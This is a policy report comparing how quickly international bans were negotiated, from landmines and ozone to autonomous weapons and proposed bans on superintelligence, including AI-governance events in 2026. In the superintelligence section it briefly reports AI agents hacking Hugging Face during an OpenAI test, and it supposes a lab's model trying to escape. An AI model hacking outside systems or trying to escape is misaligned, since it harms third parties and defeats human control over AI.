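UN votes are also weaker evidence of support for a ban than they appear. The General Assembly has voted every year since 1997 on a resolution supporting the landmine treaty, and no country voted against it until 2023, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). In 2024, 173 countries voted in favour, at least nine more than belonged to the treaty at the time. More than a dozen countries joined the treaty after first voting in favour, which suggests that some of this support was sincere. But a country can vote in favour without committing to join. Singapore did so in 2024, while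 explaining that a blanket ban might be counterproductive and that states have a right to acquire arms for self-defence.

The record of use is much less favourable. Myanmar's armed forces have laid mines every year since the monitoring reports began in 1999. Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, in what Landmine Monitor describes as the most widespread use in decades. Iran and North Korea have also laid new mines along their borders.

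War has also strained members' commitment. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and there are growing signs that its forces have used mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland left in early 2026, the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. These countries gave up mines when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely and wanted them back once it no longer did. Stigma seems to restrain governments that have little need of mines much more than it restrains those that expect to fight a land war.

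Casualty figures alone cannot show whether the mine ban treaty is working. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But that count includes casualties from unexploded bombs and shells, and from mines that armies laid before the treaty. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half that year, largely because civilians were returning home after the Assad government fell. Of the 6,279 casualties recorded in 2024, improvised mines, which armed groups often make themselves, caused 2,077. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020. That increase is more worrying for the treaty, although some of those mines were probably old as well.

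The treaty's clearest achievement is that 94 of its members had destroyed more than 55 million mines in total by 2025. Many members had therefore possessed mines, though the largest military powers were not members. Destroying these mines was useful whatever Russia did, because a destroyed mine cannot injure anyone. Partial membership would be much less useful in a ban on something that a single country could use to endanger everyone.

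Waiting for the military powers might not have produced a better result. The United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea accepted the weaker CCW rules of 1996, but Russia still mined large parts of Ukraine.

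## Autonomous weapons and superintelligence, 2012 to 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without starting to negotiate a treaty, and in November 2026 they agreed to keep talking for two more years. The much newer campaign against superintelligence has produced open letters, bills in Britain and the United States, and a declaration by 22 countries, but governments have not opened talks on a ban.

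### Twelve years of talks on killer robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report urging governments to ban such weapons before armies had them. A coalition began campaigning for a ban in April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, asked governments to halt development until they had agreed on rules.

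The campaign reached the diplomatic agenda quickly. In November 2013 the parties to the CCW, the treaty that had produced the ban on blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The coalition had started only seven months earlier, whereas Sweden had waited about seven years for a similar opening on lasers. But the CCW works by consensus, and progress after 2013 was slow.

| Date | What CCW members did |
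|---|---|
| May 2014 | Held the first informal meeting of experts |
| November 2017 | Began meeting as a formal expert group, without a mandate to negotiate |
| November 2019 | Endorsed 11 nonbinding principles |
| December 2021 | Failed to agree on opening negotiations; Russia, India and the United States were among the opponents |
| November 2023 | Told the expert group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding |
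| September 2026 | Adopted the expert group's report |
| November 2026 | Agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 |

Most governments wanted to go faster. The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. Both resolutions only called for reports and consultations, so the votes do not show that 166 governments would sign a ban.

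A better measure is the number of governments that offered to negotiate. In September 2026 more than 70 states signed statements at the CCW saying they were ready to start work that November on a binding treaty, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). That is over a third of the world's states, about the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect others to start following. It was not enough, because the objecting states included two of the leading developers of the weapons, and each had a veto.

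People who wanted a treaty disagreed about the value of the expert group's report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a floor to build on, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it a draft text that states had already agreed on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down. All three descriptions could be accurate, since Russia and the United States could accept the text after weakening it.

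### What the review conference decided

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

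Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, followed how the wording changed during the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main passages in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
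| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia did the most to block the proposal. It held up the agenda on the first day. On the last night it reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the other delegations removed them. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

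The American role is less clear. Løvold and activists quoted by ABC News blame both governments for weakening the text during the week, but in Løvold's account of the final hours, only Russia refuses particular words. The United States might have accepted the 2:00 version, or it might have objected if Russia had not done so first.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that convention five years later. The more serious losses were the reference to prohibitions and the commitment to a binding treaty. The instrument may now contain both binding and nonbinding parts, or perhaps no binding ones. Any member can veto the text when the experts finish it, and can later veto turning it into a protocol.

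Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, though ABC News describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations. The conference met neither deadline.

In 2012, campaigners were asking for autonomous weapons to be banned in advance, as blinding lasers had been. By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones had struck targets independently in a few conflicts, although they were not widely used. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), saying that such weapons were already killing civilians and spreading to "bad actors". Even on the more cautious account, it is probably too late to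 ban these weapons before their first use.

Tegmark and Løvold both want willing states to take the subject to another forum. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in 1996, less than a year after the CCW talks first broke down. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have stayed in the CCW for more than twelve years. One reason may be that a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the countries most likely to use the weapons.

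### From a pause letter to a call for prohibition

The campaign to stop the most advanced AI began in public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk.

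No leading laboratory paused, and governments did not impose a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, less than four months after the letter. The requested pause was short and voluntary, so a company that complied would have had no assurance that its competitors were doing the same.

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree internationally on what AI must never do or what people must never do with it. They left governments to choose the exact limits, but wanted them in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

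Governments had not reached such an agreement by 5 December 2026, and they could not enforce one in the 26 days left before the deadline. The deadline had allowed only about fifteen months for negotiation, entry into force and enforcement, while the Montreal Protocol took 25 months from the opening of formal talks to entry into force. The signatories may have chosen the date more to convey urgency than to predict what governments could do.

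A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the narrower *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The first signatories included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people later added their names.

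The prohibition in the 2025 statement would last until its conditions were met, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 had a minimum length. The 2025 statement is one sentence long, which made it easy for people with very different politics to sign, but it leaves out the hard parts of a treaty, such as who would judge whether scientists agreed and how to detect a secret project.

In 2026 lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 8 September 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban it permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, headed by a Cabinet member, to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

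The American bill is stricter than the 2025 statement because its ban is permanent, with no condition for lifting it. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Neither bill could bind companies working wholly abroad. But an American law would cover several of the leading laboratories, and national laws have sometimes helped bring about a treaty, as the American ban on CFCs in spray cans did.

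### September 2026 at the United Nations

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts the week's events in order. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, so he had an interest in presenting the week as a surge of support.

On Monday, 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards on AI were "unravelling". The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

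On Wednesday chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these measures is a ban, but the first two would help governments that wanted one, because inspectors would need an agreed way to tell which systems were too dangerous.

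The declaration creates no legal duties, so it is not a prohibition regime. Its 22 supporters are about 11 per cent of UN members, far short of the third that might be enough to persuade the rest to join. It also sets a looser standard than a ban on superintelligence, because a government could endorse human control and still believe that its companies could build superintelligence and control it.

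Trump's rejection mattered more because the United States is the nearest thing to a hegemon on this subject and, with China, one of the two main possessor states. It can also veto any Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1373, which would be the fastest legal route to a ban.

### Whether the Hugging Face incident was a shock

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. Campaigners had previously relied largely on forecasts and laboratory results, but governments now had a case of AI systems causing harm outside a test. Aguirre connects the UN panel's warning to this incident.

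The incident counts as a shock if it changed what governments would agree to. Within a few months, 22 countries had issued their declaration and the United States and China had a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is the kind of measure that such an incident would encourage. But the timing does not prove a connection, and Guterres had been calling for controls on AI for years. The clearest test is the American position on international rules, which Trump rejected in both September and November.

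So far the incident looks more like Castle Bravo, which alarmed the public years before governments changed their policies, than like the Dawson's Field hijackings, which a treaty soon followed. It may be too soon to tell, since only three to six months have passed and the hijacking treaty was already in draft when the hijackings happened.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported afterwards that the two countries had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced the same two agreements.

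The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI, though Xinhua's announcement used "artificial intelligence". The name is misleading because "super intelligence" here means AI in general, so the talks are not a negotiation about whether to build AI that far outperforms people.

Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An attack by AI agents on a foreign company might qualify, but a laboratory's discovery that its unreleased model had tried to escape might not, even though that discovery could be the more important warning.

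Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the partial test ban, so a modest measure of this kind can come shortly before a treaty. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for almost five years. The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and have never publicly exchanged drafts of a ban.

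According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups mattered because they could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

### What each side said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The American account of the meeting includes a definite agreement on AI that does not appear in the Chinese account.

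The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing one target, but a rule about major operations would not cover most autonomous weapons.

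The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for China and the United States to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It also said Trump had called for cooperation on superintelligence. But the ministry described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

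The two accounts are compatible if the leaders reached a spoken understanding that China chose not to announce. Xi and President Biden set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to all major military operations would be real progress only if both governments wrote it down, because a spoken promise has no verification and would be hard to enforce.

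American conduct elsewhere suggests that the narrower reading is right. Bessent gave his interview in the final hours of the CCW conference in Geneva, where American diplomats had spent the week helping to weaken a text on keeping weapons under human control. At Shenzhen, Trump also repeated that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

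### A treaty on AI that governments did finish

Governments can agree on AI quickly when the agreement forbids little. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, began work in 2022 on the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, after about two years of talks. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on 5 September 2024, the first day it was open for signature.

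The convention requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not ban any kind of AI, and only requires each party to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party may choose how to apply its principles to private companies. National defence is outside the convention's scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. China did not take part in the talks.

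These terms explain much of the speed of the negotiations. The convention is weakest on private companies and military work, and a ban on superintelligence would need to be strong on both, because the laboratories that might build it are private companies whose work has military value. Dozens of governments were able to agree on general principles for AI in two years, but that is poor evidence of how long they would need to agree on a ban.

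### The intervals

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, autonomous weapons | Campaign coalition, April 2013 | Not reached | More than 13 years so far |
| Negotiation, autonomous weapons | Not started | Not reached | None |
| Campaign, superintelligence | Pause letter, March 2023 | Not reached | Nearly 4 years so far |
| Negotiation, superintelligence | Not started | Not reached | None |
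| Negotiation, Council of Europe convention | Committee's first meeting, 2022 | Adoption, May 2024 | About 2 years |
| Shock, Hugging Face incident | Summer 2026 | Not reached | Under 6 months so far |

The negotiation interval for autonomous weapons is blank because the CCW has never had a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although its members have met on the subject since May 2014. Counting those meetings as negotiation would give an interval of about twelve and a half years. Under a stricter definition, the superintelligence campaign could start with the October 2025 statement, which was the first of the three appeals to call for a prohibition of superintelligence itself. The campaign would then be less than fourteen months long.

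### Two proposals for a deal

Researchers have already drafted a treaty, which is part of what negotiators would need. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies risks from advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI.

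The draft relies on limiting computing power, because advanced training needs large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors can count. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many, so this ceiling is far lower than the one in the 2023 pause letter. Anyone with advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

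Scher and colleagues believed that the measures would be technically sufficient if governments put them in place at once, but warned that new methods could make them less effective. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, a computing limit that was adequate in 2025 may be too high a few years later. The researchers accepted that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and they did not predict when governments might sign one.

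Plan A, a proposal in *AI 2040*, places a deal in 2029 and allows one to two years to develop verification. If governments began the technical work in early 2027, they could have the tools ready by early 2029 at the latest, in time for the deal. If they waited for the deal, inspections might not work until 2030 or 2031. Preparing verification early would therefore save more time than speeding up the diplomacy by a few months, and laboratories could begin this work without a treaty.

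### Who keeps the lead

Both proposals face the objection that two countries can agree that a technology is dangerous and still disagree about which of them should lead in it. In an interview after Shenzhen, for example, Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and also that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

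Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply that nobody can win this race, because if no one knows how to control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses as much as everyone else. Their draft therefore sets the same limit for both sides. It tracks chips because neither side trusts the other to keep its promises. Plan A addresses the same fear of cheating by allowing for verification.

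The reply is persuasive to a government that believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expects its own laboratories to find a way to control it will see a halt as giving up a victory. Verification does not remove that difference, because confirming that a rival has stopped does not show that stopping was in one's own interest.

The same limits would also affect the United States and China differently. Under the draft, countries could keep using the AI they already had, so whichever had better models and more chips at signing would keep some of its advantage. China could object to this, much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan when only the United States had atomic bombs. American officials could object that a halt would give China time to build up its own chip industry, which Bessent believes is many years behind. Neither government would have much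 reason to sign until negotiators settled what would happen to chip exports during the halt and who could end it.

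## Which factors made some bans faster than others

Governments settled six of the fifteen texts in the table below within a year of opening talks, and none of the six provided for routine inspections. The fastest worldwide text with routine inspections was the full nuclear test ban of 1996, which took two years and eight months to negotiate and is still not in force.

The table runs from the shortest negotiation to the longest. A dash marks a case with no usable figure.

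| Ban | Campaign | Negotiation | Shock interval | Hegemon's support | Forum | Producers | Substitutes | Verification | Main possessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist finance, 2001 | – | Up to 17 days | 17 days (11 September) | Yes | Security Council | Private groups | Not relevant | Reports | All states bound |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | – | 6 weeks | 10 years (Ypres) | Yes, then no ratification | Arms-trade conference | Few | Other weapons | None | Most, not the US |
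| Opium convention, 1912 | 65 years, legal makers only | Under 8 weeks | 7 months (1918 armistice) | Partly | Conference, then peace treaty | Few firms, many farmers | Poor | None | Most by 1920 |
| Ozone, 1987 | 22 years, rich countries | 9 months | 2 years 4 months (ozone hole) | Yes | UNEP | Few | In development | Reports | Most; China and India later |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | 9 to 10 years | 9 months | No shock | From September 1995 | CCW, with veto | Few | Other lasers | None | Joined |
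| Landmines, 1997 | 34 years so far | 10 months | No shock | No | New, no veto | Many | Other weapons | Reports | Stayed out |
| Hijacking, 1970 | Over 4 years | 22 months | 101 days (Dawson's Field) | Yes | ICAO | Private hijackers | Not relevant | None | Most states; not Cuba at first |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 23 years so far | 22 months | 2 years 4 months (Lebanon) | No | New, no veto | Many | Other weapons | Reports | Stayed out |
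| All nuclear tests, 1996 | 72 years so far | 2 years 8 months | No shock | Yes, then no ratification | Geneva, with veto, then UN vote | Few | Partial | Monitoring and inspections | Several have not ratified |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | – | 3 years | No shock | Yes | Geneva, with veto | Few | Other weapons | None | Joined, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | – | 3 years | No shock | Yes | Geneva | Five | Allies' protection | Inspections | Kept their weapons |
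| Partial test ban, 1963 | 9 years, three powers | Nearly 5 years | 9 months (Cuban crisis) | Yes | Three-power talks | Four | Underground tests | Each side's own monitoring | Three of four |
| Single Convention, 1961 | Not reached | 13 years | No shock | Yes | UN | Few firms, many farmers | Poor | Reports | Joined |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | 124 years | 13 years | 5 years (Halabja) | Yes | Geneva, with veto | Two large holders | Other weapons | Inspections | Joined |
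| Slave trade | 80 years | 48 years, until the US joined | No shock | Yes | None | Many traders | Poor | Ship searches | Joined late |

Some entries are judgement calls. For example, the 1912 opium convention is marked "partly" because its sponsor, the United States, was not yet the world's leading power.

### Hegemons

A dominant power's support was neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick agreement. Britain spent 48 years seeking the right to search American ships for slaves, and the Single Convention took 13 years despite American backing. The landmine and cluster munition bans each took less than two years without American support.

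The dominant power's opposition mattered more, at least where the rules gave that power a veto. The CCW conference adopted the laser protocol only six weeks after the United States dropped its opposition.

Statistical studies find little sign that powerful states speed up agreements. Moser and Rose estimate that regional trade talks involving the United States finished at a rate about 54 per cent higher than others, but the margin of error includes no effect. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz tracked 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and found that a state's material power had no significant effect on whether it signed or ratified them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study did not test whether a powerful sponsor brings other states along.

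Petrova argues that the landmine and cluster munition bans spread quickly partly because the great powers opposed them. This is plausible, since supporters no longer had to weaken the text to keep those governments in the negotiations. But the argument only explains how fast other countries joined, and the countries that stayed out held many of the weapons.

### Shocks

In the four cases where a ban followed a shock most quickly, governments adopted something diplomats had already worked out. The Security Council borrowed from a 1999 convention, the hijacking conference had a draft from ICAO, and the Treaty of Versailles brought into force a convention signed in 1912. The United States had first proposed a partial test ban three years before the Cuban missile crisis.

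Without a draft treaty, a shock could take much longer to lead to a ban. The gas attack at Ypres came ten years before a ban on using gas and almost 78 years before governments signed a ban on possessing it. Even with a draft, agreement could take years. Negotiators already had a draft chemical weapons treaty when Iraq attacked Halabja, but they needed almost five more years because the countries with the largest stocks had not settled what they would give up.

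Shocks also seem to speed up signing more than ratification. Elsig and Milewicz report that the number of countries that had signed the 1999 convention on terrorist finance rose from 42 to 131 in the three months after 11 September 2001. Many of them then took a long time to ratify it.

### Forums, vetoes and the number of parties

Existing institutions helped when they could bind countries or take a vote. They often slowed bans when one country could block a decision, as the CCW did with landmines. Under a consensus rule, a government can hold out for concessions with little risk, because the others can't use a majority vote to adopt a deal without it. The rule doesn't slow a ban that no country wants to block, as with the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

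Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in the conference paper *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a database recording how long talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. The ozone treaty fits this pattern, since UNEP had been doing preparatory work for years. The finding is about who proposes first, so it isn't direct evidence about vetoes.

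The number of parties has a clearer effect. Moser and Rose studied 88 trade agreements using a Cox model, which estimates the chance that unfinished talks will finish at any given moment. Doubling the number of parties lowered that chance by about 36 per cent, and having parties from different regions roughly halved it.

World trade rounds also tended to take longer with more participants, though less consistently. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. But two rounds with 26 participants took 16 and 22 months, and an earlier round with 38 took only seven, so the agenda must have mattered as well as the number of participants.

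Adding countries to a negotiation does not have to slow it if no single country can block the result. This is how 122 countries could sign the landmine treaty ten months after talks began. Moser and Rose's estimates are for trade pacts, which normally need every party's consent, so they apply better to consensus talks.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or an otherwise short expected life. Governments have more reason to fight over terms that will bind them indefinitely. But governments may also choose short agreements for easier subjects, so adding an end date to a hard treaty might save less time than this finding suggests. None of the six fastest texts in the table had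 an end date.

An agreement's ambition is another factor. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 trade negotiations after 1990 and found that democracies finished sooner than autocracies. That advantage disappeared when an agreement required new commitments on about 19 per cent or more of what the countries had accepted in earlier deals. A ban on a new technology would presumably be well above that level.

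### Tipping points

Finnemore and Sikkink offer the best-known account of why support for a ban can build slowly at first and then quickly. They divide the life of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade governments one at a time, usually with the help of strong movements inside each country. Once enough states have accepted the norm, others follow even without pressure at home, because their leaders want legitimacy, a sense of belonging or the respect of other governments. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

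About 48 states adopted women's suffrage in the twenty years after it reached a tipping point in 1930, more than twice as many as in the eighty or so years before. By one count, 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty banning them that December.

They also suggest that clear, specific norms spread more easily than vague ones. Drawing on work by Keck and Sikkink, they add that campaigns do well when they aim to prevent bodily harm to innocent people and the link between cause and harm is short. Landmines fit this description, but ozone depletion does not, because a CFC molecule released from a refrigerator contributes to a stranger's skin cancer decades later. Yet the ozone treaty took no longer to negotiate than the landmine treaty.

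Acceptance by a third of states is not enough when who holds out matters more than how many states accept the ban, as with the 1996 test ban and autonomous weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm can spread without every critical state, as the landmine norm did when the United States refused the treaty. They are right about the norm, but whether the banned activity stops depends on what the critical states do.

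### Producers and substitutes

The number of producers affected enforcement more than the speed of agreement. Only a few companies made CFCs and legal heroin, so governments could inspect their figures or publicly embarrass them. Millions of farmers and smugglers were much harder to police. But a small group of producers could also slow negotiations, as European chemical companies did over ozone and the superpowers did over chemical weapons.

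The availability of substitutes fits the record somewhat better. Armies that gave up blinding lasers kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons. Nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and refrigerator makers found other gases. Planters in Brazil and Cuba saw no acceptable replacement for slave labour, and heroin users saw none for heroin. Both trades survived their bans for decades.

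However, substitutes are easy to find in hindsight. Armies in 1925 had plenty of weapons besides gas and still insisted on keeping their gas stocks. A substitute seems to matter only if the weapon's possessors think at the time that the substitute is good enough.

### What the fast bans gave up

| Text agreed in under a year | What governments left out |
|---|---|
| Terrorist finance, 2001 | A definition of terrorism, and penalties for states |
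| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | A ban on making or keeping gas, and any way to check |
| Opium convention, 1912 | Limits on farming, and a deadline for ending opium smoking |
| Ozone, 1987 | Half of CFC use, and early cuts in poorer countries |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | A ban on making or storing the weapons, and any way to check |
| Landmines, 1997 | The main military powers, and routine inspections |

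Only the Chemical Weapons Convention covered possession as well as use, had intrusive inspections and brought in both main possessors. It took 13 years to negotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and also had inspectors, but it let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons. Syria took only 24 days, but it was joining a treaty that other governments had already written.

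The hijacking convention may be an exception among the fairly quick texts. It covered hijackers whatever their motive, and needed no inspectors because a hijacking is hard to hide. But governments gave up on sanctions against states that sheltered hijackers.

The ozone treaty comes closest to being both fast and complete, if it is judged over its first few years rather than its first nine months. In June 1990, three and a half years after formal talks opened, governments meeting in London restored most of the scope they had given up earlier and agreed on the fund that helped bring in China and India.

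The treaty's members never added routine inspections. They relied on each country's own reports, backed by bans on trade with countries outside the treaty. This worked well enough because a little cheating did little damage, but a superintelligence ban could fail completely even if it were 98 per cent effective.

Leaving out enforcement can make a ban faster to agree but less effective. Democracy Without Borders summarises research that casts doubt on whether treaties outside trade and finance work without enforcement mechanisms. The biological weapons ban supports that view. The landmine treaty is a partial exception, since its members destroyed millions of mines with little more than reporting duties to hold them to it, but most of them had already decided they could do without mines.

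### From signature to ratification

Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, measured the time from signature to entry into force for more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties. Their model predicts that almost all would come into force within five years where legislatures had little say, but only about half where both chambers had to approve them. Alliances raised the chance of entry into force at any given moment by about 11 per cent.

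Pairs of countries with the most similar UN voting records were predicted to finish an investment treaty within about 20 months, compared with about 40 for pairs whose records were less alike than average. These treaties are low-stakes and involve governments that usually get on, so rivals can expect more trouble agreeing on something that affects their security.

Studies of arms treaties also link insecurity to slower ratification. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, found that countries with active rivalries ratified more slowly between 1976 and 2020. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, a survival analysis of three treaties, argues that an insecure environment delays or prevents ratification. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have left the landmine treaty, which suggests that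 insecurity can also lead countries to withdraw from treaties they have ratified.

Tough verification does not seem to deter governments from ratifying treaties they have signed. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of signatories that never ratified across 128 arms control agreements. That share was, if anything, slightly smaller for treaties with more verification mechanisms, though the relationship was not statistically significant. Onderco and Vignoli similarly found that states were quicker to join treaties with precise terms and more powers delegated to outside bodies, but slower to join those with stronger obligations.

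These results cover only treaties that governments finished negotiating. Disputes over inspections come earlier and can prevent a treaty altogether, so the results don't conflict with the 13 years it took to negotiate chemical inspections. Once negotiators have settled those disputes, inspections may reassure a legislature that the other side will keep its word.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider domestic politics the more likely obstacle. American treaties need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, which they call the highest threshold among democracies. Presidents can avoid the vote by making a political agreement, such as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, but President Trump later abandoned it.

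In Elsig and Milewicz's data on 13 prominent treaties, each extra delegate a country sent to the talks made that country between 1.5 and 5.3 per cent more likely to sign, perhaps because negotiators become attached to a text they helped write. But larger delegations had no consistent effect on ratification.

### How much fifteen cases can show

Fifteen cases are too few to separate the effects of the seven factors in the table, which would have 128 possible combinations even if each were a simple yes or no. Several factors also tend to occur together. The 1987 ozone treaty had a hegemon, a shock, a forum, few producers and substitutes in development, so we can't tell how much each one contributed to its speed. The cases also influenced each other, because negotiators borrowed wording from earlier treaties and campaigners copied earlier campaigns.

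The table includes only bans that reached an agreed text, so it omits failures such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to ban nuclear weapons. The United States was the most powerful country and the only one with the bomb, Hiroshima had recently shocked the world, and a new UN commission provided a forum for negotiations. These conditions seem very favorable, but the plan failed within months because the Soviet Union, the only other country whose agreement was essential, wanted its own bomb.

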